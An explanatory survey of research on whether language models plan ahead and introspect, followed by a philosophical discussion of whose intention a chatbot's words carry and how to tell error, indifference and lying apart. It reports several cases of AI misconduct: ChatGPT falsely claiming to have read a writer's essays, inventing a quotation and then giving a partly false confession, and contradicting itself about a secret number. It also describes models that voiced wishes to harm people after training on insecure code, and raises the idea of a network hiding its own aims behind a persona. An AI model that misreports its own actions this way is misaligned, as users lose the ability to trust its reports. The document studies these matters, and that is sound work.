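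A network may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Suppose a tiny network has two activations, both of which are 1 when the question is about Spain and 0 when it is about France, and computes its answer from the first one alone. A probe that reads the second activation will identify the country every time. But if an experimenter changes the second activation from 1 to 0, the network will still answer "Madrid".

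Probes can also predict future words that the model hasn't planned. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, although continuing the series takes no planning.

An intervention can suppress a state, add one (called steering), or copy activations from a run on one text into a run on another (called patching). Almost any large disturbance changes the output, so researchers need a comparison. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used patching to change which word a model rhymes with. As comparisons, they replaced the activations with zeros or with activations from a sentence about the weather. These replacements produced the target rhyme very rarely, if at all.

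Interventions have their own weakness, which Ma and Rui acknowledge. A state that researchers insert may affect the output even if the network doesn't normally rely on such a state. The evidence is stronger when removing a state that was already there also changes the output.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

A rhyming couplet is a good test of planning because its last word has to rhyme with the last word of the line before. A model could produce the same second line either by writing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or by picking the rhyme first and writing towards it.

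In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to find out which method Claude 3.5 Haiku uses. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) and *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) both describe the experiment. Lindsey's team gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it typically continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The team had trained a second network to break the model's activations into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to a single concept. At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

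This shows only that information about possible rhymes was present. The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They could also make the model write "green", which doesn't rhyme, by adding the pattern for that word.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" before the model had written the middle of the line, both the last word and the words leading up to it changed. The model wrote "a powerful", which prepares for "habit", instead of "like a starving", which prepares for an animal. If the model selected a rhyme only on reaching the end of the line, suppressing "rabbit" should not have changed the middle.

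This is good evidence that the model had a target word in advance, at least for this couplet. But as Maar and colleagues point out, the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

Hanna and Ameisen use the experiment to define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal state causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later. In backward planning, the same state also causes the model to produce earlier words that suit the later one. They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin." A model may already represent Austin when it reaches the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably didn't cause it.

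In "The capital of Spain is Madrid", a state representing Madrid at the word "Spain" would likewise meet the first condition and fail the second. To test for backward planning, researchers would need a reply whose earlier words depend on the city, such as "It's an inland city, Madrid." If suppressing the state early in the reply changed "inland" to "coastal" and "Madrid" to "Barcelona", the state would meet both conditions.

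### Which models plan

Nainani and colleagues gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," which rhymes just as well. They then looked for features that promoted a later word and affected the output before it. A feature qualified only if subtracting it changed the next token, changed at least one token between that and the later word, and removed the later word altogether.

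No feature passed the test. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only immediately before that word. Others responded to the sounds of the rhyme or to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". Gemma-2-2B therefore seems to have found its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

The same model did sometimes plan when writing computer programs. In one task, it had to sort a list of records by their second entry. When it was about to write a comma inside the sorting command, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would come eight tokens later and specify the entry to sort by. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvising even from one token to the next.

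Maar and colleagues found planning in all 23 open models they tested. To switch the rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they subtracted the average activations at the end of "-ing" lines from the average for "-ight" lines, then added 1.5 times the difference at a single token at the end of a new first line. One Gemma model had continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the intervention, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They did the same for other pairs of rhymes.

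Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light" even without the first line. Every model chose a word from the right rhyme group more often than chance.

Hanna and Ameisen began with a task that requires looking only one word further ahead. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after it is "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they examined in detail, the largest, with 14 billion weights, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much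 more likely.

In a similar task, some of the smaller models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They had computed the number but hadn't used it to choose the verb, a simple example of information that appears late in a sentence without having shaped the words before it.

Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models rhymed their couplets more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but even these models seldom planned far ahead. They could induce some planning of both kinds by steering the models towards particular words in ordinary prose, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

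Ma and Rui compared two places where a model might keep information about the rhyme: the last word of the first line, and the line break after it. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", and copied the activations at one of these places from the second run into the first. They then counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". With five such pairs of lines and 20 samples from each, copying all layers at once gave these results:

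| Model | Rhymes switched by changing the last word | Rhymes switched by changing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information to produce the rhyme. In that model, the last word of the line controls the rhyme in the early layers, and the line break takes over at around layer 30. Most of the transfer runs through five attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Copying only what those five heads passed from the last word to the line break switched 57% of rhymes, nearly as many as the 63% that Ma and Rui got by replacing everything at the line break at the best single layer.

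### Why the studies disagree

The four follow-up studies count different things as a plan:

| Study | Models | What counts as a plan | Verdict on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | A feature for one later word that also affects the words before it | No planning |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights | A state at the end of the first line that controls the rhyme and affects the words before it | Planning in every model |
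| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights | A feature for a later word that causes both that word and suitable words before it | Early rhymes, but little preparation for them |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models with up to 70 billion weights | A state at the line break that controls the rhyme | Planning in Gemma-3-27B only |

The biggest disagreement is between Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui, and it is mostly about what to call the same result. Maar and colleagues accept a state at the last word of the first line, while Ma and Rui do not. When Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering, they again found that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B respond to a change at the last word and hardly at all to one at the line break.

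Two people writing the second line of a couplet might rhyme with "fright" in different ways. One keeps looking back at "fright" while writing, and the other has already written "night" in the margin. Changing "fright" to "fear" would affect both of their lines, and both might choose their middle words with the rhyme in mind, but only the second person has a target separate from the line they are rhyming with. Most of the open models seem to work like the first person, and Gemma-3-27B and Claude 3.5 Haiku more like the second.

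The studies also differ in how specific a target they look for. Maar and colleagues steer the model towards a whole group of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", while Nainani and colleagues look for a feature that represents the specific word "habit". A model could prepare for a rhyme group without having picked a word, in which case it would pass the first test but fail the second.

Some of the negative results may be due to the methods. Nainani and colleagues examine only features that help to predict the next token, and those features come from a separate network that only approximates the original. Their failure to find a plan is therefore weaker evidence than the near-zero figures of Ma and Rui, who replaced all the activations at the line break.

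Models still differ in ways that size alone can't explain. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B but, unlike it, doesn't use the line break. So neither the planned "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku nor the improvised "habit" in Gemma-2-2B shows whether some other chatbot plans. All these models are well behind today's best, which may plan a good deal more if planning keeps growing with scale as it did in the Qwen-3 models.

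### "Did you mean to say that?"

One could also ask a model whether it meant what it said, but a fluent answer proves little by itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) addresses this problem by changing the model's activations and checking whether its answer changes to match.

The experiment uses prefilling, in which someone other than the model writes part of the model's reply. The researcher shows Claude a sentence and asks which word comes to mind, then fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply. Next, the researcher asks whether Claude meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude usually says, correctly, that it was an accident.

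Lindsey then repeats the conversation but changes the model's activations. He records the activations when the model reads "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words, which leaves a pattern that roughly stands for bread. He adds this pattern to the activations at the original sentence, before the prefilled reply. The conversation still contains the same words, but the model may now say it meant to say "bread" and make up a reason why the word came to mind.

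Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of a sentence and a prefilled word, and counted how often the model called the word an accident. In Claude Opus 4.1, planting the matching concept beforehand significantly reduced this rate when it was planted in layers slightly past the middle of the network. For comparison, Lindsey planted the concept of another random word, to make sure that the match mattered and not just the disturbance. He also checked whether the model could copy out the sentence correctly, in case the planted pattern had overwritten the sentence.

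Lindsey found no similar effect when "bread" was planted after the prefilled reply, during the question about whether the model had meant the word. If thinking about bread while answering were enough to make the model accept the word, this should have worked too. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on its activations from before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many older Claude models showed it to some degree.

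It is less clear that those earlier activations amount to an intention. Lindsey suggests that the model uses them to check how likely the word was, and he treats its earlier prediction of the next word as its "intention". This is plausible for a chatbot, because the program draws the chatbot's words from those predictions. But a prediction, like the forecast about the joking writer, can give weight to several options at once.

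The result is also a reason to doubt chatbots' reports of their own intentions. The researcher chose the word "bread" and planted the concept, yet the model's response still described the word as intentional. That judgment changed with the model's internal state, as Anscombe's account would require, but the explanation given for it was made up.

G. and Lindsey found a related effect in Llama-3.1-70B without planting an artificial pattern. They prompted the model to answer a request and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. They then replaced the activations the model had stored for an open-ended request ("Think of a food") with those from a request that named a specific food ("Describe haggis").

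If the model had freely chosen another food, it could now wrongly report that its answer had been prefilled. G. and Lindsey produced this mistake in all eight subjects they tried, including food, sports and philosophers. They also ran the test in reverse by prefilling an answer to the open request with an opening about haggis. In five subjects, the model normally noticed such prefilling with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth.

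The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the model had finished its answer. This is consistent with Lindsey's finding that planting "bread" afterwards didn't work, because that intervention added a concept at the later question, while the swap altered the stored record of the earlier request. In both experiments, the activations from before the reply affected the verdict.

The swap replaced the stored state that G. and Lindsey describe as the model's intent, but it also replaced the model's record of what the user had asked. If that record is about haggis and the answer is about pizza, the model could detect the mismatch without consulting any intention. Lindsey's original experiment is less open to this explanation because he checked that the model could still read the original sentence. He worked on both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

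### Noticing a planted concept

In another experiment in Lindsey's paper, the researcher tells the model that someone may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asks whether it notices one and what it is about. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injected concept, it never claimed to notice one.

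That experiment tests whether a model can detect interference. A model could do this well and still be unable to tell whether it had intended to say a word, or the reverse. The two abilities also seem to work differently inside Claude Opus 4.1. The model detected concepts best when they were planted about two thirds of the way through the network, but planting them there did not change whether it accepted a prefilled word.

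Most of the criticism concerns detection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" are always true together. They added a third kind of trial, in which the user's message tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and nobody changes its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected planted concepts much as Claude had, but they often reported a planted thought in these trials too. The models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart even when Singh and colleagues gave them a separate answer for interference through the text. Gemma-3-27B also failed this harder test.

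One of Singh and colleagues' two conditions for introspection is that a report must depend on internal states and not just on the text. The experiment with the prefilled word meets this condition by design, because the conversation about "bread" contains the same words whether or not Lindsey has planted the concept. Singh and colleagues did not run that experiment, and their results don't show that it fails.

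Their other condition is a bigger problem for the "did you mean it" experiment. The model must represent something *about* its own states, and they argue that accurate reports can't establish this. Their example is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some activation passes a threshold. A similar rule could output "accident" whenever a word fits badly with earlier activations, and it would give the same verdicts as Claude without representing any intention. This matters less for whether the model had an intention than for whether it knows what it intended, since someone can intend to say a word without reflecting on the intention.

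Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, accept that models can detect a planted concept but argue that they do so without identifying it. They planted 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported a planted thought in 53.9% of coherent trials, but correct identifications did not exceed 13.9% at any layer. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three quarters of the time. Its reports were also not entirely trustworthy, since it sometimes said that it could feel its hands when a concept was planted.

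They also stopped steering the model once it began to answer. It still detected the interference about as often, but named the planted concept much less often. This suggests that continued steering eventually pushes the right word into the answer, even if the model didn't recognise the concept at the start. In another version, they prefilled an early reply with the concept's name to see whether this helped the model identify the concept, but they never asked the model whether it had meant to say the word.

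If Lederman and Mahowald are right that the model detects only that something is odd, detection can't explain the result with "bread", because it couldn't distinguish a matching concept from a random one. Accepting the prefilled word must then depend on comparing the word with the earlier activations, which fits Lindsey's finding that it involves different layers. Their criticism therefore doesn't undermine the "did you mean it" experiment, and may help to separate it from general anomaly detection.

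Researchers still dispute whether a model that detects a planted concept can ever identify it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during an early part of the conversation and removed it before asking about it. When they gave the model a text explaining how a model could detect a planted concept, its probability of saying "yes" was 39.9% with a planted concept and 0.8% without one. When they had the model choose from a list of nine concepts, its late layers indicated "programming" almost every time it was the right answer, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of a planted concept can persist in a model without the model recognising them.

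*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed support for detection. The researchers planted a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Three fairly small models found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures are for concepts that the researchers had chosen because the models located them well. The models did not locate random disturbances of the same size.

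They traced the ability to two groups of attention heads. One group affects whether the model reports anything, and the other, which has only one or two heads, helps select the position. Replacing the first group's outputs with those from an undisturbed run could stop the model reporting a position even when the second group still supplied one.

Zou and colleagues also reply to Singh and colleagues that noticing an anomaly in one's own activations is a kind of introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change and isn't just the result of that change directly influencing the model's wording. That seems fair for the modest sense of introspection that Lindsey uses, though it doesn't meet the stricter demand for a representation of one's own states. Their experiment gives no evidence about whether a model meant to say something, because a model that correctly reports interference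 at the sixth word has reported only where someone else changed it.

### From a planned word to an intention

If Claude 3.5 Haiku did choose "rabbit" at the end of the first line, that choice comes closest to what Bratman calls an intention, a commitment that guides what follows. The "rabbit" state formed early and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. But a commitment should also rule out alternatives, and "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time. To test for commitment, researchers could steer the model towards "habit" after it has written "His hunger was", when either ending is still possible. If the model returned to "rabbit", it would seem to have been committed to that word, whereas if it switched, it may only have been leaning towards it.

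Dennett would care more about whether an aim helps to predict the model's behaviour. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose another rhyme rather than just any word that made sense. One would predict this of a system that wants to complete the couplet and can't use its first choice. The "green" result is a partial counterexample, because the model used the planted word instead of a rhyme.

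Davidson would require a desire and a belief that together caused the choice. Ma and Rui changed something like the belief when they made models respond as if the first line had ended in "fear". A desire to rhyme would be a separate state, and changing it should stop the model from rhyming while leaving its information about sounds intact. None of the couplet experiments isolates such a state. They also don't test the definition by Ward and colleagues. To do that, researchers would have to check whether the model still prepares for "rabbit" when something else guarantees the rhyme.

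An intention to communicate requires more than a planned word, since a state for "Madrid" could lead to "Madrid is the capital", "Madrid is not the capital" or a joke about Madrid. To show that a chatbot is going to assert something, researchers would need to find a state that distinguishes between these sentences. Lindsey mentions representations of whole statements as a possible subject for later experiments.

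Planning a rhyme also doesn't require an audience, since a poet can choose "rabbit" without planning to show anyone the poem. To meet Grice's conditions, the model's choice of words would have to depend on its representation of the user's beliefs. Kwon's experiment with people who wanted praise or criticism came fairly close, because changing a state related to what the user wanted changed the reply, but what a user wants to hear is different from what the user believes.

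To test whether a model aims to inform its users, researchers could start with a user who already knows the capital of Spain and only wants help pronouncing its name. If a probe found an internal state that encodes what this user knows, researchers could copy only that state into a conversation with someone who doesn't know the capital. A model that aims to inform the user should then stop explaining that Madrid is the capital, even though the question and the model's information about Spain haven't changed.

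Grice's condition about recognition would need a further test. Suppose the user says they expect a joke answer. If a speaker wants the user to believe them partly because the user recognises that wish, the speaker has a reason to add "I'm serious" before naming Madrid. If suppressing the model's representation of the user's expectation removed those words but left the answer unchanged, the model would be choosing some of its words according to how the user will take them.

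## Whose intent it would be, and how to judge a false statement

If researchers found a state that made a chatbot choose its words for their effect on the user, they would still have to decide whose intention it was. It could belong to the network, the character that the text portrays, the company that built the system or the user who asked the question. People care about this most when a chatbot says something false, because they want to know whether anyone lied.

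### A network and the characters it writes

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, attribute a chatbot's beliefs and aims to the character the network plays. A conversation usually begins with text, hidden from the user, that describes a helpful assistant and may include a sample exchange. The network continues this text much as it would continue a play script. If someone asks for the capital of France, it produces "Paris" because the assistant in the script would answer that way. The assistant knows this in the same sense that Hamlet knows about his father's murder. On this account, the network itself has no beliefs or goals, not even simulated ones.

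Shanahan and colleagues describe the network as a simulator, an idea that people experimenting with GPT-3 developed in 2022. The comparison is with the laws of physics, which apply equally to a burglar and to the lock he is picking. Similarly, one network can write both sides of a quarrel, and with a different opening it would write a character with the opposite aims.

Nothing about a base model seems to require the extra assumption that the network is itself an actor whose one real wish is to play every part well. An actor with that wish should try to steer conversations towards parts that are easy to play. Pretraining does not reward this, because the network's own output never affects what it has to predict next.

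The argument is weaker for chatbots that have had further training. Shanahan and colleagues say their account is about base models, and that reward training may start to break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues also describe a test. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and then asks yes-or-no questions. Suppose the chatbot answers that the object isn't alive, is smaller than a shoebox and belongs in a kitchen. The person gives up, and the chatbot says it was thinking of a teaspoon. The person then regenerates that reply, and this time the chatbot says it was thinking of a corkscrew, which also fits all the earlier answers.

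Someone who had thought of a teaspoon at the start would not name a corkscrew at the end. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never chose an object. At each point there was only a set of objects that fit the answers so far, which they call a superposition, and each new answer made the set smaller. They think the same is true of the character, which the conversation narrows down but never completely fixes.

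*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the test into a classroom exercise and compares it to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's version of the game, in which nobody picks a word beforehand and the answers determine the object.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version on four open models. The models either hosted a game of Hangman or played a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the secret. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate that fitted what the model had already said. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and rejected the alternatives.

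| What the model could draw on | Passed at Hangman | Passed as the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| All its private reasoning from earlier turns | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A short private note, rewritten at every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

Much of the failure therefore comes from what the surrounding system stores between turns. A person who forgot everything after each question and could only reread the conversation would also do badly, unless they had written the word down.

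Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model with only the visible conversation can't keep a fixed secret without giving it away. They consider two secrets that both fit the conversation so far but require different answers to the next question. The model receives the same text in both cases, so it gives the same probabilities to the possible answers and can't be right in both.

The proof applies to a secret that could have been either of the two after the same opening. It doesn't cover a network whose weights lead from that opening to "teaspoon" every time. Such a network could answer consistently by working out "teaspoon" again at each turn, without having stored the word or revealed it in the conversation. Because the proof doesn't rule out every fixed secret, the case against these models depends on their low scores.

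*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) reports an equally clear result from five games played with a commercial product, ChatGPT Voice, in November 2026. In each game, ChatGPT said it had picked a five-digit number. For each guess, it then had to report how many digits were right and in the right place, and how many were right but in the wrong place. A program chose every guess from the numbers that still fitted all of ChatGPT's answers.

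ChatGPT contradicted itself in all five games, by the seventh turn at the latest. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685, but when the program guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that two digits were right. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT gave one in four games, and each time the number contradicted most of its answers. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten. Five games on one day are a small sample, but anyone can check the contradictions by arithmetic.

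Consistent answers would not have shown that the host had picked a number, either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that never picks one. For each guess, it chooses a random number from those still possible and answers as if that were the number. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average against this host, the same as against an honest one. Only copying the conversation, or making the host commit to a number beforehand, would expose it.

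The same problem affects attempts to use the game as a test of lying. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked models to secretly choose an object from a short list, then split the game into parallel conversations to see whether a model would deny its own choice. If a model chose one of the remaining objects and denies all of them across the conversations, one of those denials is false. If it never chose, it had no choice to deny, and the false statement was its earlier claim to have an object in mind.

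The test reveals less about the Madrid answer. A chatbot playing twenty questions could choose any object, but the question about Spain has one correct answer, so a chatbot that regenerates its reply will name Madrid again. Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that some newer systems keep their private reasoning from one turn to the next. If such a system wrote down "teaspoon" at the start of a game, it could reveal a teaspoon every time it regenerated the final reply.

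### How training selects a character

The character of a commercial chatbot is also much less open than the object in the game. If you generate a reply a hundred times, the same polite assistant will usually appear in all of them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to write a huge range of characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character would give the reply it contains.

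This explains some otherwise puzzling results. Researchers trained a model to write code with security holes in response to ordinary requests, and in unrelated conversations it began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but a programmer who inserts security holes unasked is probably malicious or careless, while one who does so on request is following instructions. Researchers also trained a model on text saying that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

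Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything a chatbot does. At one extreme, the network might have no aims of its own, so that every aim belongs to a character. At the other, it might have alien aims and use the Assistant to hide them. In between, it might contain a simple mechanism that switches between characters in ways that earned rewards. For example, a mechanism that changed character whenever a user seemed bored would keep people talking, even if none of the characters wanted that.

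One of their experiments counts against the idea that the network is a purely neutral engine. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which the user was about to toss a coin, rather than write the Assistant's reply. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The network continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many such pairs of tasks, the base model mostly gave heads and tails about equal probability.

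So the Assistant's preferences affected words that weren't its own. Marks and colleagues see several possible explanations, including that the network acquired the preferences itself, or that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the network writes. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these, but it suggests that the network and the character are not sharply separate after training.

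### Whether a portrayed intention can be a real one

Hamlet intends to kill Claudius, but his intention puts nobody in the theatre in danger. If a chatbot's intentions are like Hamlet's, they would seem not to be real.

Marks and colleagues describe a story that a base model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To write this well, the network has to represent David's aim, but that aim affects only Linda, who is fictional. When the Assistant answers a question about Spain, it is addressing a real user. If a state representing the Assistant as wanting to inform this user helps to select the words, and the user is informed as a result, that state functions much as an intention would, even if it began as part of a portrayal.

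The detective in the earlier case can represent a suspect's plan to leave the country without planning to leave, but he has aims of his own, which keep the suspect's plan from controlling what he does. If the network has no aims apart from those of its characters, nothing similar keeps a portrayed aim from controlling its output, so the detective is not a counterexample. A novelist who posts a letter in a character's name is a better comparison for anyone who wants to deny that the portrayed intention is real. The letter reaches a real person, but the intention behind it is the novelist's, because she had her own reason for sending it. On the simulator view the network has no such reason, so either the character's intention produced the words or no intention did.

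Which of these is right depends on the account of intention, but a portrayed intention could in principle meet the conditions that Dennett, Davidson or Bratman set. Someone who still denied that the intention was real would have to hold that representing an intention never amounts to having one, whatever the representation does. It is hard to see what would support that claim apart from the word "portrayed".

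Shanahan and colleagues come close to this conclusion for practical reasons. They write that if a chatbot can send emails or move money, the difference between playing a character that acts for itself and really acting for itself starts to look moot. They are right about the harm, but harm is poor evidence of intention, since a misprinted bank form can also cost someone money. For the chatbot to intend the harm, the aim it portrays has to control the effects. In a footnote to a later paper, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan writes that the role-play account lets people use anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity". That is reasonable for everyday talk, but it doesn't help us decide whether a chatbot lied.

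### Developers and users

People have long accepted that a machine can pass on what its designers mean. If a bank's computer sends a customer a letter that nobody typed, the customer can still hold the bank to it. When a program turns weather data into the sentence "Rain by noon", the forecasting office has told the public to expect rain. Stone and Stojnić cite the philosophers Philip Nickel (2013) and Mitchell Green and Jan Michel (2022), who argue that such systems speak as proxies for the people who design and run them.

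*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay on nonsite.org, applies a similar idea to chatbots. Its author shares an email account with a son who is also called Samuel. When their bank writes to "Samuel", the name refers to only one of them, although no employee had either in mind. The general intentions of the bank and its customers are enough to settle which one. A thermostat that displays "70.3 F" states a truth because its makers designed it to. According to the essay, ChatGPT's answers are likewise true or false because its makers designed it to answer questions truthfully. A network with identical weights that had formed by accident would not state anything.

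Stone and Stojnić's earlier objection applies here, since engineers don't choose a chatbot's particular sentences. Unlike the bank's program, a chatbot also generally has no fixed data to put into words. When ChatGPT offered to look at "those pieces" (Amanda Guinzburg's essays), no designer had decided that it would need to refer to essays or that it should use those words to do so.

It doesn't matter that the designers' intentions were general. The bank's programmers had never met either Samuel, but their program contains a rule that links the name in the letter to a customer's record, so we can trace any letter back to what the bank undertook to tell that customer. We can't trace a chatbot's sentence back to a decision by its developer in this way.

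The purpose a chatbot was designed for can still provide a standard for judging the sentence. A thermostat that displays 70 degrees in a freezing room is wrong, and a chatbot designed to give true answers has failed if it answers "Barcelona". But the thermostat's maker has not asserted that the room is warm, much less lied about it. Similarly, a chatbot's answer can fail the developer's general purpose without being the developer's own assertion.

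Developers sometimes choose a chatbot's words. Marks and colleagues discuss training a chatbot to give a set reply when someone asks about its emotions. If a company wrote such a reply and trained the chatbot to repeat it, the company would be telling its users something, much as a bank does in a form letter.

Users can also become speakers by adopting a chatbot's words, usually after it has produced them. Someone who asks for a letter of condolence, reads it, signs it and sends it means what it says, as a politician means a speech that an aide wrote. A user who asks for the capital of Spain because they don't know it isn't using the chatbot to tell themselves the answer. The image generators discussed earlier under authorship differ because the person who prompts a picture is usually the one who shows it to others.

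### Error, indifference and lying

A person who says something false may believe it, which makes it an error. They may believe it is false and say it to get someone else to believe it, which is a lie. Or they may not care whether it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this third kind of talk bullshit, and thought that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, pays no attention to the truth.

In "ChatGPT is Bullshit" (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that "bullshit", in Frankfurt's sense, fits chatbots better than the usual "hallucination", which suggests that a system has misperceived something. They define soft bullshit as talk without concern for truth, and hard bullshit as talk that is also meant to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its makers designed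 it to produce text that looks human. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends, in their view, on whether one can attribute intentions to it.

Their argument for the soft kind infers how a system works from what it was built to do, and earlier examples such as Othello-GPT call that inference into question. A network trained to produce plausible text may contain states that track the facts and control many of its answers. A chatbot's indifference to truth can therefore vary from one sentence to the next. Its answer may depend on the facts when it names the capital of Spain but not when it claims to have picked a number.

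Shanahan and colleagues suggest a way to tell the three apart by generating the same reply many times:

- If a system is making something up, its answers will vary a good deal in meaning.
- If it has wrong information, they will agree. A system whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final will keep answering that France are the champions.
- If it is playing a deceiver, its answers may also agree within one conversation but will change with what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer misleads one buyer, who knows only the mileage, about the car's age, and misleads another, who knows only the age, about its mileage. Someone who plays both buyers can catch the dealer.

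The test is easy to run and needs no access to the network's internals, though it can misclassify a stock phrase. A chatbot that says "Yes, I've read it" every time someone sends a link gives steady answers. But it could be saying this because people usually do when they are sent something, even if it has no internal state that represents the document as present.

### The essays that ChatGPT had not read

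When ChatGPT claimed to have read Guinzburg's essays, it used a stock phrase, that it was reading every word, and an invented quotation. Stone and Stojnić report that when she pointed out that the quotation wasn't hers and pressed it further, ChatGPT said it could usually open and read articles on the website Medium in full, but that Substack was more restricted, so it had never seen the essay in question. This confession was also partly false, because ChatGPT had not read the Medium articles either.

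The character may have had no definite intention when it first claimed to be reading. That claim fits an assistant who has read the essays, one who wrongly thinks it has, and one who is bluffing. The later confession that it "never saw them" fits only some of these. If Guinzburg had regenerated the earlier reply, a different assistant might have apologised at once for a link that didn't open. As with the corkscrew, the later text may have made it true that the earlier answers had been a bluff all along.

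| Candidate | Accounts of intention it might meet | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Davidson's, if it registered that no essay had arrived and an aim to be believed produced the claim. The conversation shows neither | Comparing activations when the essay is pasted in and when there is only a link, then changing the state that differs |
| Character | Dennett's, to some extent. A wish to please predicts both the praise and the apologies | Generating each reply many times, to see whether the same assistant appears |
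| Developer | None for this sentence, although OpenAI may have intended the warm and confident manner | Instructions to raters, and records of whether OpenAI knew that ChatGPT claimed to read pages it had not opened |
| User | None. Guinzburg wanted to know the truth and asked for it | The conversation is enough |

The remaining accounts are harder to apply to the claim. It is hard to find the commitment Bratman describes, because ChatGPT dropped the claim under pressure. It also gave a new explanation each time, which fits poorly with Anscombe's requirement that a speaker know what it is doing. To apply Ward and colleagues' definition, researchers could rerun the conversation with Guinzburg saying that she already knows ChatGPT has read everything. If it still volunteered that it had read every word, it was probably not making the claim to get her to believe it. Grice's conditions would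 also require that ChatGPT's words depended on her recognising that it wanted to be believed.

An experiment on the activations could help to separate error, indifference and lying. Suppose researchers find a state that registers whether the text of an essay is present in the conversation:

- In an error, the state wrongly indicates that the essay is there. Correcting it should turn the claim into an admission.
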